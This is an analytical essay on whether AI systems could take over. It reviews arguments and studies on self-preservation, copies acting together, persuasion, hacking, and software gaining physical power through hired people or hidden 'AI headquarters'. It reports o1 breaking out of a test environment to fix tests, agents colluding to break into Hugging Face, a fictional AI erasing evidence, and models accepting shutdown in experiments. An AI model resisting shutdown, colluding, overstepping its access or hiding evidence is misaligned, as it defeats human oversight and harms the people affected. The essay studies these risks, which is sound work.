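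A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Gwern cites the debacle at the trading firm Knight Capital and explains that high-frequency traders can't keep many people in the loop, so losses can mount before anyone understands what has gone wrong. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters, such as someone hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects that the pressure to use them will remain.

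None of these controls requires tasks to be short. An agent can work for a week with a complete log and a working stop button, and a firm may delegate more once it has both. The demand for checks will weaken as agents improve. If the error rate in the earlier example fell to one job in 10,000, checking every job would save money only if an error cost more than $500,000. Firms also tend to ignore damage to other people unless the law makes them pay for it.

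### What buyers reward and what they don't

Buyers value agents that can work for a long time, plan, correct their own mistakes and remember what they have learned about a project. They also value some restraint, because an agent that stops to ask is worth more than one that spends a night building the wrong thing. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

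Almost nobody would pay for an agent that wanted to preserve itself, or that carried one customer's aims into another customer's work. A company that cancels a project wants the agent to stop working on it. Such aims would have to arise as side effects, which is plausible. Staying switched on and getting access to more computers help with nearly every long task, so training on thousands of such tasks might teach an AI to value them generally. Drexler adds that language models learn from text written by people who want to survive and gain power, and that the models can imitate them. He considers these risks avoidable because developers can change the training or the design.

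Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such side effects to be harder to avoid. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that AI tends to become more driven as developers train it to be more effective. They cite OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That behaviour is worrying, but o1 was still trying to complete its assigned work, so the case shows determination within a task and not aims beyond it. One researcher Hadshar interviewed for her 2023 review thought that systems at the time were probably not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking, and was very unsure how much this would change. Agents have since become much more persistent, mostly in pursuing goals that people gave them.

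Customers would notice and complain if an agent regularly kept following instructions they had cancelled, so developers have a commercial reason to fix this. Developers have much less commercial reason to find an unwanted aim that affects behaviour only in rare situations, such as when an agent has a real chance to escape supervision.

Some buyers want agents to pursue goals that have no end date. The most autonomous uses in Anthropic's data included monitoring computer systems and trading cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A trading agent can have a long-term goal without any aim beyond its task, because the task can go on indefinitely. Its owner would want it to make as much money as possible and also to stop when told. Those wishes conflict if the agent can work out that it would lose future profits by stopping. A buyer who sees only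 the returns may not notice the conflict until they try to switch the agent off.

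## Whether many copies of an AI would act together

An owner can probably contain one trading agent that resists being switched off, but millions of agents resisting together would be harder to contain. Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat people without being smarter than them depends on AIs being that numerous. It also depends on the fourth bridging premise, that many copies of an AI would act together towards a common end. Companies can already run millions of copies of their models, but there is much less evidence that those copies would jointly pursue an aim nobody gave them.

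### How many copies there could be

Training an AI takes vastly more computation than running it, so the hardware used to train a system can then run a great many copies of it. In the footnotes to the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky gets his figure of several hundred million copies by assuming that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the same computation could run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. Hardware that finished the training in three months could run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

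Karnofsky took these figures from a range of estimates in a report by Cotra, and says that the report's central assumptions would have given even more copies. Chan and colleagues instead estimate that OpenAI already has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of a word. On AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the daily total by this average gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their claim of "at least millions" comes from the bottom of that range.

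Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* made a similar calculation in October 2025 and got 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million workers. GPT-5 needed far more tokens than that to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks, which lowers the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000.

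Each copy seems to need much less computation than Karnofsky assumed, but there is also much less hardware to run copies on. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so at 500,000 tokens a day, an AI researcher would use 30 to 170 times less computation than one of Karnofsky's copies. At the rate OpenAI was running its models in late 2025, however, 10^30 calculations would have taken about 270 years. The lower computation per copy raises the estimated number of copies and the smaller amount of hardware reduces it, which puts the newer estimates in the millions or tens of millions.

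For simplicity, Karnofsky also imagined that human-level AI would arrive all at once, as a single system, around 2036. AI has learned some jobs long before others, so Epoch AI counts workers only for tasks that AI can already do. Chan and colleagues' figure applies to a future AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

Twenty million researchers would be only about 0.6% of the world's workforce. Karnofsky's argument depends on a population closer to humanity's, so the copies would have to multiply first. Chan and colleagues calculate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand an automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, which would turn 20 million into 2 billion. The argument from numbers therefore requires further growth in efficiency or hardware, though not superhuman intelligence.

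### Teamwork and shared aims

When copies work together on an assigned task, people supply the goal, usually set up a way for the copies to communicate, and step in when something breaks. Copies that acted against people would have to settle on a goal nobody had assigned, find one another, choose a moment to act, and hide all of this from staff who can read their messages.

Karnofsky assumes that copies of an AI would manage to act together. He says he won't go into how, beyond remarking that they could open email accounts and write to each other. This is reasonable in an essay about whether an attack would succeed, but the essay therefore provides no evidence that copies would join one.

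Shared aims matter mainly if nobody orders the takeover, and the same is true of persistent goals. The best reason to expect copies to share aims is that they all have the same *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A company can make a million copies of a model by copying a file, and all of them will have had exactly the same training, whereas the members of a political movement had different upbringings. If training has given a model an aim that persists across tasks, every copy is disposed to pursue it.

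*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes several reasons why copies might cooperate. They might care about each other, or about their group, for its own sake. They might share a goal and help each other only as far as doing so advances that goal. Or they might find cooperation easy because each can predict what the others will do.

Even selfish copies might cooperate if they can predict each other's choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who knows that the other reasons the same way can expect them both to make the same choice, which makes cooperation look better. Theories of rational choice differ on whether this reasoning is sound, as Perrault and Wilder note, so a copy's behaviour might depend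 on which theory it followed.

How long copies of an AI keep cooperating depends partly on why they cooperate. Copies that cooperate only because they share a goal should stop once their interests diverge, while a copy that cares about its group should keep helping another copy even when their rewards conflict.

However, copies with identical weights can still have different aims, because an aim can refer to whoever has it. Identical twins who each want to inherit the family house are rivals because they want the same thing. If training taught a model to value the success of its own task, or its own continued operation, each of a million copies could have its own competing goal. Copies also receive different instructions and information. One may be negotiating for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, and neither knows what the other has seen.

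Whether copies would act together also depends on how they came to exist. Karnofsky describes a world with few advanced AIs and plenty of spare computing power, where a single AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself and then multiplies. These copies would start with the same weights, history and plan, so they would probably be much more united than copies that thousands of customers had started for unrelated jobs.

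Similarity would also help copies keep a secret. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With a thousand members, the chance that at least one reports it is about 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. But if one copy of a model decides to stay silent, the others probably will too, so adding copies increases the risk of exposure much less. If the copies have been told or have seen different things, their decisions will be less alike, and the risk will grow somewhat faster with their number.

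### How copies treat each other in experiments

To find out why models cooperate, Perrault and Wilder placed three models in a simulated economy. Each AI earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model under test chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and another AI. In some runs, its choice determined which of the two survived.

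OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 was often willing to shut down so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 extra credits. When the researchers changed only the copy's label, to "fork", it almost never agreed to. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 behaved broadly like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 valued other models' credits as highly as its own and accepted shutdown to keep them running, whether or not they were copies of it. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games.

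Neither pattern quite fits solidarity among copies, because Sol's willingness to sacrifice itself depended on a single word and Fable's extended to strangers. In another version, the researchers said that they would repeat the test many times and average the credits each model earned, so predictable copies would benefit from favouring one another. Fable started to favour its copies, but Sol and GLM mostly became more selfish. Perrault and Wilder warn that changes in framing can dramatically alter what current models do and that the test environment is obviously artificial. The choices also involved no conflict between the AIs and people, so the results bear only indirectly on a takeover.

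### Coordinating without messages

Copies that couldn't communicate safely would have to guess what the others would do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they can do this. Two copies of a model each made one choice in a game, knowing only the payoffs and that the other player was the same model. A pair scored 1 for the best joint outcome, −1 for the worst, and 0 for doing as well as the worst symmetric *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome that neither player can improve on alone.

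Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. Smaller models also did fairly well in many games where both players gained by making the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose differently. One would expect this from identical reasoners. For example, if two copies meet at a narrow door and each decides to let the other go first, neither gets through.

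This is a serious weakness, because taking over anything large requires a division of labour, but a single message or a numbered list of roles could fix it. The smaller models did even worse in games for four to six players. With three actions to choose from, nearly all of them fell below the equilibrium score in nearly every kind of game. The two frontier models had done far better in the two-player games, but Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test them in teams because it would have cost too much.

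AI agents do not always manage even to match each other's choices. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents choose inconsistently between two workable conventions, then justify whichever they chose as the only natural one. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), using models from the same family improved coordination, but people still did better on some of the tasks. Similarity seems to help copies coordinate without guaranteeing that they will.

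### Teams that can communicate

Agents that can talk to each other don't necessarily work together well. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) took problems that one agent could solve alone and split the information between two agents. The pairs did worse than a single agent that had all the information. Agents invented facts, failed to ask for what they were missing, or didn't put the answers together. Simple changes to the instructions fixed much of this, which suggests that the agents could collaborate but didn't do so reliably.

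*Silo-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can combine information that is split among them. Teams of two lost 15% to 49% of the success rate that a single agent achieved with all the information. Larger teams lost more, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. Some agents collected nearly everything they needed and still got the answer wrong. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes earlier research on seven multi-agent systems and more than 200 tasks, in which teams often did little better than a single agent. About 42% of the failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% came from breakdowns between agents.

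These tests measure how much a team loses by splitting information that one agent could have handled. Teams are more useful on projects too large for any single agent. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. In 11 days, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step) and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

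*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how each statement depended on smaller ones and which statements were ready to work on. They wrote 6 billion tokens in 11 days, which by Chan and colleagues' conversion rate equals the work of about 1,100 expert researchers over the same period. The number of agents is therefore a poor guide to how much work a team can do.

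Anthropic then had 1,000 agents reproduce the proof without that platform and without a researcher directing them. The company gave them 60 statements to prove, 47 results from the earlier proof and a shared database, and appointed one agent to lead the other 999. It let the agents decide how to divide the work and use the database. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the earlier one. They did much better than the 50-agent teams in *Silo-Bench*, though the earlier proof had already shown that the approach would work.

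Mathematics of this kind also suits teams unusually well. Lean checks every piece, so no agent has to trust another's work, and an error in one proof can't go unnoticed and invalidate the rest. A plan to seize power would have no such checker, and the agents would have to organise it under supervision. In Martin's account, a classifier examined every command before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions afterwards.

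Nobody told the agents in these experiments not to cooperate. In 2026, however, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. It is much stronger evidence of whether copies would act together against their developers' wishes than any game is.

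Why they cooperated is less clear. Perrault and Wilder point out that some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success for the group's. They might have cared about the group, expected similar agents to serve their goals, or simply found it easy to coordinate with near-duplicates. At least one agent declined to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version of the investigation posted on the forum LessWrong. Breaking the rules together to do well on tests is very different from sharing a plan to disempower humanity. But a developer can't assume that copies will stay separate just because it told them to.

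### Whether rival AIs would keep each other in check

Even if all the copies of one AI acted together, other AIs might stop them. If many companies and governments have advanced systems, perhaps none can overpower the rest. Chan and colleagues likewise say the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI, but replies that it offers no reassurance if AIs in general have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. The danger then depends on how many AIs there are in total, and what resources they have, compared with humans.

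His reply assumes that AIs from rival developers would side with each other. They might not, because two AIs can both disagree with humanity without agreeing on anything else. Suppose one group of AIs controls 30% of the world's resources, a rival group controls another 30%, and people control the remaining 40%. The two groups could win by joining forces, but each would then have to trust the other with what they had won. Either group could also win by siding with people, who could offer it a share of resources or protection from its rival.

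People can exploit such a rivalry only if they can tell which AI is honest. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American government has two rival AIs, Elara-3 and Agent-4, test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its developer. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its records, and it casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, which suggests that competition between AIs can be useful even when the evidence is unclear.

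By then, though, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China it joins forces with a rival developer's AI, Deep-1, which is also misaligned. To keep either from betraying the other, they merge hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single entity. A story can't show how likely such a merger is, but this one identifies something Cold Takes leaves out, a way for AIs with different goals to make a deal they can both trust. The scenario calls it a corporate merger, and those are difficult even for companies that have lawyers and courts to enforce their agreements.

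There may also be fewer independent AIs than organisations using them. If a thousand companies and fifty governments each rent one of three models, the balance of power between those organisations could depend on three sets of weights. Different models might also share some aims, because their developers train them on similar text by similar methods.

In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky also describes a more hopeful balance, in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. This would require reliable ways to measure which AIs are dangerous, not just rivalry between AIs, and he suggests stopping any AI whose developer refuses to have it measured. A developer with one trustworthy AI could run millions of copies of it to watch the others, although any flaw the developer had missed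 would be in every copy.

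## Whether greater intelligence brings the abilities that win conflicts

The fifth bridging premise is that an AI system that excels at paid work or AI research will also excel at persuasion, cyber operations, strategy and weapons research. The premise matters because even a million perfectly coordinated copies of an AI would lose a conflict if they were bad at deceiving people, breaking into computers and planning a campaign.

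There is decent evidence that AI systems that are good at ordinary work also tend to be good at persuasion and hacking. The systems that score highest on tests of persuasion and hacking are general-purpose models, which their developers also use for programming and office work. Whether these skills would be enough to win a conflict depends on the opponent. An AI that out-argues a champion debater has beaten one person who had no AI. To overpower humanity, it would have to beat governments, companies and armies that have their own AI, and few experiments test anything like that.

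### Cognitive superpowers

The usual starting point is Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", abilities far beyond those of any human. In Karnofsky's summary on Cold Takes, Bostrom imagines an AI that can:

- research how to build better AI, and end up with a system that has extraordinary other abilities
- hack into software across the world
- manipulate human psychology
- quickly generate vast wealth for itself or its human allies
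- make better plans than people could imagine, and avoid any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop
- develop weapons that are quick and cheap to build but can overpower human armies.

An AI wouldn't need all six abilities at the start. If it were superhuman at AI research, it could build a successor with the abilities it lacked. Other abilities could also help it gain the missing ones, though less directly. An AI that excelled at hacking could steal computing power for training, and one that excelled at trading could pay people to hack for it.

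This argument is stronger for some abilities than for others. AI learns fastest where a computer can score its attempts. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program works, so an AI could practise hacking millions of times. It could not practise real coups this way, and if it practised on simulated ones, it might learn only how the simulation works. Superhuman AI research should therefore lead to superhuman hacking fairly quickly, but to superhuman political strategy more slowly, if at all.

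### Where extra intelligence helps less

No player, however intelligent, can beat a ten-year-old who plays noughts and crosses correctly, because correct play guarantees at least a draw. In Go, the best programs play far better than the best humans. Real tasks also differ in how far greater intelligence can improve on human performance, and much of the dispute over this premise is about which tasks resemble Go.

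Some things are hard to predict however well one reasons. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the current state grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, extending a useful forecast by ten days takes measurements about a thousand times as precise (2^10 = 1,024), and better reasoning can't replace them. Wars and elections differ from the weather, but they can also depend on small events that nobody recorded.

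Experiments also take time. A better scientist may need fewer of them, but the obvious test of whether a material can survive six months of heat takes six months.

Opponents also respond, so only the difference in ability between the two sides matters in a conflict. A chess program that easily beats a grandmaster has no edge over another copy of itself. Similarly, an AI could become much more capable every year without gaining an advantage over a rival that improves equally fast. The danger comes when one side pulls far ahead. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power, such as those between states or branches of government, work only as long as nobody can think and act far better than everyone else.

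### "AI as Normal Technology" and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this premise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that people have always increased their power through technology. Modern humans have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. In their view, AI is another such technology, so it should be compared with people who use it. They see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI".

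Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people where speed is decisive, as in chess. They think few real tasks are like that, and that for the exceptions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools and keep overall control. In many other areas, they expect that randomness limits performance, leaving an "irreducible error", and that people are already close to that limit. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

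*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI. For example, a bank's AI might be brilliant at finance but still unable to move money without a second signature.

AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified ordinary people who did better, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still. Evolution didn't select people for well-calibrated probabilities, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit. AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not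 have much room left to improve.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that the comparison with people who use AI is true by construction, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the pair. The pair can keep improving even after the human has stopped contributing, as happened in advanced chess. It adds that AI's advantage isn't always speed, since humans had plateaued at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

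The objection works if the question is whether people still contribute anything. For a conflict, however, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare AI with people who use AI, because those people are the opponent a hostile AI would face. The comparison favours the people only if their AI is nearly as capable as the attacker and doesn't take its side. Neither condition would be certain to hold if one developer were far ahead, or if most organisations rented the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover the conflicts in which superiority would matter most.

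### Persuasion

AI is now clearly better than skilled people at changing minds in a text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares their ratings with those of people who chatted about something unrelated to politics.

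| Persuader | Average gain in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of them another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

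The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' writing pace, roughly 50 words every minute and a half. It normally wrote about 300 words in under a second. At the slower pace, it also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI seems to have won mostly through the volume of information it could deliver, and there was no sign that it had a deep insight into human psychology. Speed may account for nearly all of its advantage here, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought speed was irrelevant to most tasks.

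In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. This result doesn't refute the prediction about self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly. *AI is not normal technology* cites more serious cases, including suicides linked to chatbots and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that chatbots can contribute to dangerous acts, but not that they manipulate people better than humans do.

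The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and by then its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

People are much harder to persuade when they haven't sat down for an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point, which is well within the range of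 chance, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21.

The chatbot rarely had an opening to raise basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw over twice as many arguments for basic income but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had told the chatbot to be restrained and hadn't trained it to persuade, so a determined company might persuade users more, but it would be easier to catch.

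This is fairly reassuring about an AI that tries to win over the public in secret, but less so about one that targets a few powerful people. A minister who discusses policy with an AI adviser every day would give it far more chances to persuade than an ordinary user does, and Chan and colleagues worry about targeted persuasion of such people. Neither experiment tested this kind of persuasion, or what happens when a decision needs several people's approval.

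Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI-written text, so their results show an advantage over individuals without AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) comes closer to comparing AI with institutions. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But a campaign can rent the same models as its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then shift to the companies that control the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. A hostile AI that both campaigns relied on might have similar power if nobody compared what it told each side.

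### Cyber operations

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, which uses the flaw to do something the program's owner doesn't want. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on the two skills and found clear support for a leap in only one of them.

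AI models' ability to develop exploits did jump. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview's score was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

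Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the software library curl and raised four false alarms. Curl was an especially hard test because its maintainers audit it heavily and had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in judging which flaws are real and serious, partly because it can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

The same skill helps defenders. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of *penetration testing* (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expected something like this, because defenders can probe their own software and fix it before attackers can exploit it.

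This works only if defenders get good models early and install fixes quickly. If an attacker's AI can turn a published flaw into a working exploit in one day and a hospital takes 30 days to update its computers, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields, but the hospital's update schedule may still depend on people. Epoch AI concludes that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

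Tests on whole networks provide less evidence about strong opponents. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In one simulation, the model took over the network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded. But the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

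The best evidence that AI can succeed against a real institution is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were working on the security tests that led to the break-in, and they coordinated through a makeshift message board. This shows that AI can sometimes defeat an organisation with AI expertise, but human hackers also break into companies. Disabling the computers of several governments at once, while their own AI systems searched for the intruder, would be a far larger task.

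AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would hold against a much more capable AI. Most security practice assumes that an attacker won't devote a state's resources to a single target. Intelligence agencies can't assume that, so they protect their computers and also worry that their own employees might be spies. An organisation that relied on AI for its defence would likewise have to ask whether that AI was loyal, and an AI could find many security flaws without being loyal.

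### Forecasting and strategy

Strategy is harder to test than hacking because real campaigns happen only once. Forecasting is a reasonable proxy for part of strategy, since choosing between plans requires predicting where each would lead.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting events. A system from Cassi AI was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate how well superforecasters would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using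 the 2024 forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time.

People did better against AI in teams. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025. One of the four margins could have been due to chance, and AI has improved a lot since. The synthesis also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate, so human teams can improve along with the bots.

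A market price combines the judgement of everyone who trades, including people who use AI, so it is the closest of these opponents to an institution equipped with AI. AI hasn't clearly beaten it so far. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, each started with the market's price. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

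*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that also did worse than the market consensus. But when its developers averaged its forecasts with the consensus, the average beat the consensus alone. The market's forecasts could evidently be improved, which counts against the idea that human forecasting is already at an irreducible limit. Still, the best result came from people and AI together, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

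Even an AI that clearly beat the markets might not be a great strategist. An enemy who discovers a plan will try to defeat it, whereas voters don't try to prove an election forecaster wrong. A strategist also has to hide intentions and hold allies together. However, an AI with only ordinary foresight could win if it acted before its opponents had decided what to do.

### Weapons research

Weapons research includes both work that AI can do on a computer and work that needs laboratories and factories. Greater intelligence helps most with the computer work, so an AI might produce excellent designs long before anyone could test or build them.

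The value of a lead in design depends on whether the field favours attackers or defenders. Chan and colleagues say that progress in fields that favour defenders could even make the world more stable. Biology may favour attackers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. An AI no cleverer than the ones defending humanity might therefore win by choosing a field like this, if it could get the weapon made.

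## How software could gain physical power

An AI that has designed a weapon still needs people or machines to build it. It also needs them to repair its power supply, guard its servers and enforce its orders. The sixth bridging premise is that software can get these things done through machines or through human proxies, people who act on its behalf.

How much physical power an AI needs depends on its aim. Causing a disaster might take very little. Ruling people takes a lasting ability to pay or coerce them and to stop them from switching the AI off. Doing without people takes an entire industrial economy.

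### Somewhere safe from shutdown

On Karnofsky's slow route, hostile AIs need property of their own so that people can't shut down their servers. His Cold Takes essay calls such a place an "AI headquarters" and imagines it containing factories as well as servers. Human allies could pay for it with money from trading or from inventions the AIs gave them. The legal owners would be people, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. The AIs might not need an ally for some purchases, since a customer can rent server space without turning up in person.

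Karnofsky expects an AI headquarters to grow like a business, by making money and spending it on computing power, property and factories. People might also unwittingly build robots with a back door for the AIs. Eventually the headquarters might be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries. They might also hesitate because they could see the AIs gathering resources and breaking rules but not know how far the AIs meant to go.

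Criminal groups already rent property through front men, so the early steps are realistic. The later ones are harder to believe, because a site with enough factories and weapons to deter an army would be hard to hide from its suppliers, neighbours and electricity company. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Such people would be a serious threat, but they would have their own food and power, while AIs have the great weakness of starting out on computers that their opponents own, house and supply with electricity.

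### Hiring people

An AI can get a person to act on its behalf by paying, persuading or threatening them. That person can do physical work, sign a lease, open a door or talk to an inspector.

AI agents can already search for people and hire them for errands on the website RentAHuman. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the company says more than 500,000 people have registered. The article describes tasks that range from plausible jobs to nonsense, some of them posted by humans. The company says the site's uses include an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for robotics firms. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) analysed 303 of the site's tasks and found that 99 came through channels meant for software. Some of the tasks were abusive, including fraud. A person may have told the software to post any of them, so these figures show that AI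 can hire people, but not that it does so for its own purposes.

A human proxy who knows about a plot may report it. People don't all think alike, so each human accomplice adds more risk of exposure than an extra copy of an AI would. An AI could reduce this risk by telling each person very little. But workers who don't know what a job is for are more likely to misunderstand their instructions and can't spot mistakes in them. Threats may keep people quiet for a while, but they also give them a strong reason to look for a way out.

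A proxy also has to be able to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. In the study, 153 people with minimal experience had eight weeks in a biology laboratory to attempt five tasks, such as growing cells. About half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the best models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

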